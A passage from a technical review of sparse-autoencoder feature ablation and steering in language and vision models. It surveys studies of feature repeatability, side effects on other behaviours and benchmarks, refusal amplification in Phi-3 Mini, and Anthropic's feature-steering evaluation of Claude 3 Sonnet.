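| DINOv2, layer 6 | 12% | 13% | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 41% | 43% | 33% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, smaller dictionary | 70% | 72% | 58% |

Almost no control pairs passed, and none did when the second SAE had random directions or when the partners were shuffled. Matched features therefore often have the same function, but in the first setting nearly nine out of ten did not.

Two features can have similar directions and still fail because they are active at different places in an image. For two features of equal overall strength, the error at the edited layer is 2 − 2cρ, where c is the cosine between their directions and ρ measures how well their strengths agree across the images. If c and ρ are both 0.9, the error is 0.38, which is too high to pass. The error at the edited layer correctly predicted the final result for about 99% of pairs, so most failures came from differences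 between the dictionaries rather than from the later layers.

The table shows that a mix of several features from the second SAE reproduced the ablation hardly better than a single feature did. If the second SAE had merely split the first one's feature, the mix should have reproduced it. The dictionaries must therefore often divide up the activations in ways that don't match.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) found a related problem in language models when they varied the amount of training data instead of the seed in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, they compared each dictionary with one trained on 500 million tokens. Only 2% of features had a close match after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. Yet the SAEs trained on less data reconstructed the activations almost as well, so good reconstruction does not mean that another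 training run would find the same features.

Ghosh and colleagues also describe a finding by Gerasimov and colleagues that features which vary with the seed often lie in groups, and that each group covers a region of activation space that recurs across seeds. Similarly, two maps can cover the same field even if one has axes running north and east and the other north-east and north-west. Removing only the eastward part of a position on the first map has no equivalent on the second, and no fixed mix of the second map's two parts will reproduce it. Removing both parts gives the same result on either map. If SAE features behave like this, editing a whole group could be more repeatable than editing any one member.

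An experimenter who ablates "the French feature" ablates a French feature from one SAE's dictionary. The edit does change the model, but another SAE might have no single feature with the same effects, or might have a cleaner one. The image results may not carry over to language models in detail, but a claim about a feature is still stronger if the experimenter repeats the edit with an SAE trained from another random seed.

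### Adding a feature's neighbours

If an SAE splits a concept among features with similar directions, steering with a feature and its neighbours might give better control than steering with that feature alone. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, tested this on three tasks: making text more positive, making it less toxic, and controlling which answer a model gives when its sources of knowledge conflict.

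The usual methods rank features by how differently they behave on good and bad examples, then steer with the top k, often a hundred or more. Liu and colleagues found that steering success rose quickly as they added features, then levelled off or fell. They also kept the top 50 features and replaced the next 50 with random picks from those ranked 50th to 150th. Some of these mixed sets did better than the original top 100, so the ranking didn't pick the best features.

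The method starts with the highest-ranked features and adds the nearest neighbours of each, measured by the cosine between their directions. It gives less weight to less similar neighbours. The total number of features stays at k, so the neighbours replace lower-ranked features.

This raised the success rate in all 24 comparisons on Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-2B, but the median gain was only about 1.2 percentage points. The largest gain was 4.5 points, from 80.8% to 85.3%, for reducing toxicity in Llama, and the smallest was 0.02 points. On the larger Gemma3-12B, the success rate rose in 11 of 12 comparisons.

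However, when Liu and colleagues selected ten times as many features for the toxicity task in Gemma-2-2B, success fell by between 1.4 and 3.3 points with all four ranking methods. Random features from the same pool also did worse than the original selection.

We can't conclude from these results that including neighbouring features makes an edit more specific. The main comparisons measure success on the target task and the fluency of the text. Fluency barely changed, but a model could write fluently and still have become worse at arithmetic or more likely to agree with the user.

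It is also unclear whether the neighbours are parts of a split concept. The neighbours of a feature labelled as strong frustration or anger included one for profanity, which makes sense. But a feature about differing perspectives in relationships had a neighbour about programming errors, with a cosine of 0.44, about twice that between the anger and profanity features. Features with similar directions may still help to steer towards a target when their labels have little in common, but the extra features could then easily affect something else.

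### How many features to edit

In an invented example, three features each contribute 4 units to a target behaviour, which occurs whenever its total is at least 5. Each feature also contributes 2 units to an unrelated behaviour, which receives 3 more units from other sources and occurs whenever its total is at least 4.

| Features ablated | Total for the target | Total for the other behaviour | What stops |
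|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 9 | Nothing |
| Any one | 8 | 7 | Nothing |
| Any two | 4 | 5 | The target |
| All three | 0 | 3 | Both |

Testing the features one at a time would show no effect from any of them, although the target behaviour depends entirely on the three. Ablating two isolates the target, while ablating all three also stops the other behaviour. If the other behaviour needed 6 units instead of 4, ablating two would stop both, and no combination of these features would isolate the target.

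A real experimenter doesn't know the totals or which features belong together. With 64 active features there are 2,016 pairs and 41,664 sets of three, so testing every combination soon becomes impractical. It is sensible to start with features that have neighbouring directions or are active together. But absorption can leave part of a concept in a feature with a low cosine and a label that looks unrelated, as it did with "short".

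Ablating a larger set of features moves the activation further, so experimenters should compare the effect with that of ablating random sets of the same size and similar activity, as Hoang and colleagues did. They should also measure other behaviours each time they enlarge the set.

When ablating one feature has no effect, it is worth checking that the feature was active on the test inputs before looking for other parts of the network that carry the same information or for signs of self-repair. In the backbone of the robot policy π0.5, for example, ablating one feature did almost nothing, but ablating 16 random ones did serious damage. Because the 16 were random, the joint result couldn't show which of them the policy needed.

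## Side effects across many features, benchmarks and production models

Most of the experiments so far tested features chosen for a purpose and checked only a few other behaviours. They show that side effects exist, but not how common they are. To find that out, researchers have to steer with a large sample of features or run many different tests on the same edit.

### What a typical edit disturbs

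Duan steered with 300 features in each of four language models: GPT-2-small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Duan excluded features that were almost always or almost never active, but did not choose features for any particular purpose. Each edit added a feature's direction, with a coefficient of 1, at the last token of a 48-token passage from Wikipedia.

Besides counting the later features that an edit disturbs, Duan measured *stability*, which is how similar an edit's effects are in different passages. If Δᵢ is the list of changes to the next-token scores in passage i, and Δ̄ is the average of these lists over all passages, then

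stability = average of |cos(Δᵢ, Δ̄)|

A score of 1 means that the edit affects the same words in the same proportions everywhere. The score uses the absolute value of the cosine, so an edit that promotes certain words in one passage and suppresses them in another still counts as stable. Some of the analyses used a signed version, which lowers the score for such reversals.

In the final test, groups of features had an average stability of 0.80 to 0.88 in Pythia and 0.54 to 0.61 in GPT-2, but only 0.17 to 0.22 in Gemma and Llama. If the effects in the 256 passages used for Gemma and Llama had nothing in common, stability would be about 1 ÷ √256, or 0.06. The edits therefore had some consistent effect, but at a cosine of 0.2, the common pattern accounts for only about 4% of the squared size of the change in a passage. Trying one of these features on a few prompts could give a poor idea of what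 it does elsewhere.

However, these edits were gentle. In Llama, the vector of changes to the next-token scores had a length of about 12.8, which is a typical change of only about 0.04 per token across a vocabulary of 128,000. Edits strong enough to change what the model writes might have more or less consistent effects. A coefficient of 1 is also not equally strong in all four models, so the figures don't show that larger models have less stable features.

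At this strength, the edits did limited damage to other features. We estimate from the reported averages that an edit in Llama changed about three features by more than 0.05, out of a fixed panel of frequently active features four layers later. Nobody checked whether those changes affected the model's behaviour.

### Predicting side effects before steering

Measuring side effects takes many runs of the model, so Duan tested whether measurements that need less compute could predict side effects. Some can be calculated from the dictionary alone, including the length of a feature's direction and its *crowding*, the average absolute cosine between the feature and its nearest neighbours. Others describe how often the feature is active and which features are active with it. Another is the *direct effect on the output*, the change in next-token scores that the direction would cause if it skipped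 the remaining layers.

Linear formulas combining these measurements were fitted to four fifths of the features, then tested by ranking the rest by how many later features each would disturb. The correlation between the predicted and measured rankings was 0.63 in Llama, 0.61 in Pythia, 0.56 in GPT-2 and 0.38 in Gemma. Although these formulas left out the feature's usual strength, they did better on average than formulas based only on that strength or on how often the feature was active.

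No single measurement was the best predictor in every model:

| Model | Strongest single predictor | What it predicted | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | Crowding | Number of later features disturbed | 0.47 |
| Pythia-70M | Direct effect on the output | Number of later features disturbed | 0.39 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Length of the vector that detects the feature | Signed stability | 0.35 |
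| Llama-3.1-8B | Direct effect on the output | Number of later features disturbed | 0.46 |

By the first-order rule, how much an edit disturbs a later feature depends on how closely the edited direction aligns with that feature's gradient. Crowding and the direct effect on the output are only proxies for these gradients, and their accuracy can vary between networks and dictionaries. A proxy also can't distinguish features that have nearly the same value on it. GPT-2 and Pythia had the most crowded dictionaries, so crowding had more chance to matter there. Gemma's dictionary was much less crowded, and in Llama the direct effect on the output varied more between features than in any other model.

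Duan offers this only as a possible explanation, because four models are too few to test it and each came with its own type of SAE. Duan also tested the Llama model with a dictionary of about 128,000 features instead of about 32,000. The formula still predicted side effects better than the simple baselines, but it was less reliable for selecting clean features, so its reliability depends on the dictionary as well as the model.

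The size of the edit may also explain part of the predictive success. With the coefficient fixed at 1, a feature with a longer direction moves the activation further, and in Llama the direction's length had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the size of the effect. We expect larger edits to disturb more features, whatever their meaning.

The final test deals with this better. Duan used the formula to pick one group of features that should steer cleanly and another that should not, tried to match the groups on expected effect size, and steered with both in new passages. Duan measured collateral as the number of later features disturbed, divided by the size of the effect on the output.

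| Model | Stability, predicted clean | Stability, predicted messy | Collateral, predicted clean | Collateral, predicted messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 0.610 | 0.538 | 3.49 | 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 | 0.803 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.433 | 0.450 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.209 | 0.281 |

The formula found more stable features in GPT-2 and Pythia, and features with less collateral in GPT-2, Gemma and Llama. The other differences could be due to chance. The reduction in collateral was clearest in Llama, at about 26% with almost the same effect size. In Gemma it was only 4%, and the groups also differed slightly in effect size.

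These figures compare the features predicted to be best with those predicted to be worst, so the gain over picking features at random is smaller. In GPT-2, the clean group's advantage in stability was 0.071 over the messy group but 0.032 over random features. Its reduction in collateral also faded when the coefficient rose from 1 to 2. Screening features with gentle edits may therefore be a poor way to predict what happens at the strengths people use to change a model's behaviour.

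### Are the easiest features to steer also the messiest?

Crowded features can also be attractive for steering because they sometimes need smaller coefficients. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) looked for the smallest coefficient at which a feature raised a model's refusal rate on 100 safety-related prompts by 10 percentage points. It tested features that were more active on such prompts than on neutral text and that had some effect on the output. In Gemma-2-9B, features in crowded parts of the dictionary needed smaller coefficients, with a rank correlation of −0.55. The correlation was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B, at −0.27 for the best measure, and in Qwen3-8B there was none among the features that reached the threshold.

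They suggest that a smaller push is enough when the overlapping neighbours also promote refusal. In Gemma-2-9B, the neighbours of the easiest features were on average 3.4 times as closely aligned with the general refusal direction as those of the hardest features.

Crowding was also the best single predictor of disturbance in GPT-2, so the features that are easiest to steer could have the most side effects. But they also need a weaker edit. Suppose a crowded feature disturbs twice as many other features per unit of strength as an isolated one, and reaches the target at a strength of 2 instead of 5. If disturbance is proportional to strength, the crowded feature causes 2 × 2 = 4 units of disturbance and the isolated one causes 1 × 5 = 5, so the crowded feature is the better choice. If it disturbs three times as many, the totals are 6 and 5, and the isolated one is better.

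Khan and colleagues didn't measure off-target effects, so we don't know which case is more common. They plan to compare features both at the coefficient each one needs and at the same low coefficient.

Some of their other results suggest that these edits may not be specific. In Llama, all 300 selected features raised refusals by at least 10 points at some tested strength. The model may have hundreds of features that contribute to refusal, or many kinds of strong edit may make it refuse more. Testing the second explanation would require steering with random features or directions.

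They also discarded steered answers that had collapsed into repetition or nonsense, about 24% of the total at layer 20, before calculating refusal rates. This is sensible for measuring refusal, since a string of repeated words isn't a refusal. But a collapsed answer is itself a side effect, so leaving these answers out can make a feature look easy to steer even if steering it makes many answers useless.

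### The cost of amplifying refusal

An earlier experiment did measure how amplifying a refusal feature affects a model's other abilities. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) wanted to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft chat model, harder to misuse without retraining it. They asked it how to make a Molotov cocktail, and it refused. Fewer than 100 features were active on at least two tokens of the refusal. The researchers fixed candidates from this group at a high value, tested them on 250 other prompts and kept the one that most consistently increased refusals of harmful requests.

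The table shows the effect of fixing this feature at 10 or 12. For comparison, it also shows the effect of a system prompt, a standing instruction to consider safety before answering. The refusal rates come from Wild Guard, a set of safe and unsafe prompts, many of them disguised.

| Method | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K (maths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
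| System prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Feature fixed at 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Feature fixed at 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

The feature had the intended effect. It also helped against attacks that lead a model towards a harmful answer over several turns. At the higher setting, their average success rate fell from 55.9% to 32.6%. The system prompt did slightly better on these attacks, at 29.4%, and hardly affected the exam scores.

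The side effects grew much faster than the benefit. Raising the value from 10 to 12 increased refusals of unsafe prompts by about 5 points, but it also increased refusals of safe prompts by 28 points and lowered the MMLU score by 23 points and the maths score by 34. An experimenter who chose the setting with the most refusals of unsafe prompts would have picked a badly damaged model.

O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in the steered model's answers to the benchmark questions, so refusals don't explain its lower exam scores. The model answered more questions incorrectly, including questions in harmless subjects such as maths.

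To see whether refusal was to blame, the experimenters amplified a second feature, which made the model talk about Western philosophy. Benchmark scores could fall even further. In one answer, the model claimed that the computer scientist Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The loss of ability is therefore not specific to safety features. The two features have such different meanings that the similar damage more likely came from how strongly they were amplified than from both concepts mattering for school maths. Still, two features are a small sample, and the philosophy feature was also active during the original refusal. Moving random features the same distance would have made a better comparison.

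Fixing the feature at one value probably made this worse, because it changed the feature most on the inputs least related to refusal. Suppose the refusal feature has a strength of 7 on a harmful request and 0 on a maths question. Fixing it at 12 adds 5 on the harmful request and 12 on the maths question.

This is consistent with the intact MMLU score after ablating the French feature in Gemma 3, because ablation changes nothing where a feature is inactive.

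One remedy is to steer only when a separate classifier judges that a prompt may be harmful. Most maths questions would then be unaffected, but harmless prompts that the classifier misjudged would still be steered. O'Brien and colleagues ran an initial test of this idea. They also found that the trade-off was not limited to Phi-3 Mini. When they repeated the main experiment with a refusal feature in Llama 3.1 8B, refusals of unsafe prompts rose from 59.8% to 80.0%, and the MMLU score fell from 68.0% to 59.1%.

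### Steering compared with prompting and simpler methods

Side effects would matter less if SAE features gave control that other methods can't. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared a dozen ways of making a model include a given concept in its answers. They took the concepts from automatically written labels of SAE features, with 500 for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, they steered the model while it responded to ordinary instructions, such as a request to write a poem.

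Another language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (c), for responding to the instruction (i) and for fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 ÷ (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

If any of the three is zero, the overall score is zero. A fluent answer that ignores the instruction therefore gets no credit, however often it mentions the concept. These are the averages over the four layers for five of the methods:

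| Method | How it works | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A written instruction to include the concept | 0.894 |
| LoRA | Trains a small set of extra weights on examples | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Learns one direction for detecting and adding the concept | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | Adds the direction of the feature with that label | 0.165 |

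The lowest score above zero is 1, which an answer gets with one point in each category. An average of 0.165 therefore means that at least 83.5% of the answers steered with SAE features scored zero, because they failed completely on at least one of the concept, the instruction and fluency. These answers used the steering strength that had worked best for each concept on a separate set of instructions.

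The instruction score is the closest thing in this benchmark to a measure of side effects. It fell steadily as the edit got stronger, for every steering method. At any given instruction score, ReFT-r1 included the concept more successfully than the other methods. Since ReFT-r1 also adds a single direction to the activation, the poor result for SAE features has more to do with which direction is added and isn't an inherent limit of adding only one.

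The label may be wrong about what the feature does. Wu and colleagues accept that automatic labels often describe single words and miss broader ideas, and that this partly explains the low scores. They then selected the features that best detected the concept in labelled text. This improved detection a great deal, but the steering score fell slightly, to 0.157.

Several later papers argue that the problem is how features are chosen. Arad and colleagues, in *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025), give each feature two scores. The input score is high if the words that the feature's direction promotes match the text that activates the feature. The output score is high if those words match what the model writes when steered with the feature. Features with high output scores steered much better, while those with high input scores were fairly ineffective even when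 they seemed relevant to the concept. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) also selected features by their effect, measured by how much they changed the model's confidence in its next token. This raised average steering scores in all three models tested, most in the smallest.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) reply most directly in *Steering LLMs?*. They replaced the automatic labels with tags, such as "baseball", that people had put on posts in online question-and-answer forums. A feature got a tag if it was active on a large share of the words in posts with that tag and seldom elsewhere. They dropped rare tags and features with low output scores, kept the best 50 matches, and chose a separate strength for each. On several forums, features in Gemma-2-9B steered about as well as the LoRA method had in the original benchmark, but prompting remained better.

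Jørgensen and Hansen's results show that some SAE features steer well when their labels are right, but not that most do, because they kept only the strongest matches, whereas the original benchmark sampled concepts from a long list. Their labels also seem easier for a model to understand, since prompting scored higher with them too. Dropping the requirement for a high output score made little difference, which is surprising because Arad and colleagues had found that score very useful.

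Better labels may not make an edit more specific, and these tests don't measure the steered model's other abilities. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model, and think this makes it less useful in products than in research.

### Bias and political opinions in Claude 3 Sonnet

The best-known edit to a production model is Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with its Golden Gate Bridge feature amplified, which Anthropic briefly released to the public in May 2024. The model kept bringing up the bridge in conversations about other things. This is good evidence that the feature can make the model talk about the bridge, but it is also an extreme off-target effect, because someone who asks for a recipe doesn't want to read about the bridge. Nearby features may also contribute. *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper* says that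 features close to this one concern other things in San Francisco and California.

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 other features of the same model more systematically. Most had labels related to social bias, political views or neutrality. The tests covered nine kinds of social bias, opinions on abortion and immigration, and general knowledge.

Accuracy on MMLU stayed fairly steady at steering factors between −5 and 5 and fell sharply beyond them. This range was the same for all 29 features, which surprised the researchers. In the *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”*, Durmus and colleagues (2024) give an example in which the model completed a sentence about a nurse while they amplified a feature labelled "gender bias awareness". Without steering, the suggested endings used both "he" and "she". At a factor of 5, the model used "she" and added a comment about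 nursing as a mostly female profession. At 12, the completion was about women in primary-school teaching instead of the nurse.

The same feature had unexpected effects inside the safe range. Raising its factor from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10%, which means the model's answers became more biased. The feature is active in discussions of gender bias, but we can't tell from this whether it makes the model avoid bias or display it. The age bias score rose even more, by 13%, although the feature isn't necessarily active in discussions of age.

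The political features also affected answers on topics outside their labels. A feature labelled "pro-life" raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while the feature for worries about immigrants taking jobs changed it by 3.9%. An experimenter who relied on the labels to control opinions on immigration would have chosen the feature with the smaller effect.

Anthropic highlights these cases because they are striking, so they show how large off-target effects can be in a production model, not how large they usually are. The study reports no comparison with random directions, so we can't tell how much a random edit of the same strength would have changed the answers.

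Some of the spread may come from what the model has learned about people's opinions. To check this, Durmus and colleagues left the features alone and told the model in words what view of abortion to take:

| View of abortion in the prompt | Anti-abortion answers | Anti-immigration answers |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly for abortion rights | 13.1% | 40.9% |
| Generally for abortion rights | 12.8% | 16.3% |
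| Mixed feelings | 46.5% | 34.2% |
| Generally against abortion | 83.0% | 51.5% |
| Strongly against abortion | 68.1% | 48.5% |

The prompts didn't mention immigration, but the generally anti-abortion prompt produced about three times the share of anti-immigration answers that its opposite did. People's opinions on the two subjects are often correlated, and the model has probably learned this. If so, even a feature that represented only opposition to abortion could shift answers about immigration, because later layers would apply the learned correlation. But the strongest prompt in favour of abortion rights also produced many anti-immigration answers, which the correlation doesn't explain.

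Written instructions also have side effects, and Anthropic found them about as precise as feature steering in this limited comparison. Amplifying two features related to neutrality and multiple perspectives reduced all nine kinds of social bias, and the multiple-perspectives feature did so without making the model less accurate on the bias questions. This broad effect is useful for reducing bias in general, but if the aim is to change only one kind, the other eight changes are side effects.

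### What an average score can hide

A model's overall score can stay the same after an edit even when many of its answers change. Suppose a model gets 70 out of 100 questions right, and an edit makes it get seven of those wrong and seven others right. The score is still 70, although the edit changed whether 14 answers were correct. To detect this, a researcher has to compare the answers to each question with and without the edit.

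Averages also combine large and small effects. Steering Claude towards multiple perspectives lowered its overall bias score by about 3%, but its age bias score by 17% and its disability bias score by 7%. The 13% rise in age bias from the gender feature occurred at strengths that did little damage to scores on MMLU, which doesn't measure bias.

A low score can overstate how much knowledge a model has lost. Amplifying Phi-3 Mini's refusal feature made the model much more likely to choose answer C in the MMLU exam, which has four options per question. A model that always chose C would score about 25%, whatever it knew, so some of the fall to 36.0% may reflect a preference for C rather than lost knowledge. The score on the maths benchmark also fell, which is harder to explain this way because the model has to work out numerical answers.

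Rare side effects are the hardest to find. In the comparison by Wu and colleagues, the final score for each concept came from only five instructions. If an edit caused a serious error in one answer out of 100, five answers would have a 95% chance of containing no such error. Errors that rare would also barely change the average over 500 concepts.

The answers in that comparison were also at most 128 tokens long, and Anthropic acknowledges that its reliance on multiple-choice questions is a limitation. None of the studies of sampled features, refusal, concepts and bias described here had a steered model use software tools or carry out a long task. In those settings a language model works in a closed loop, as a robot does, so an edit that slightly lowers the quality of single answers could do far more damage.
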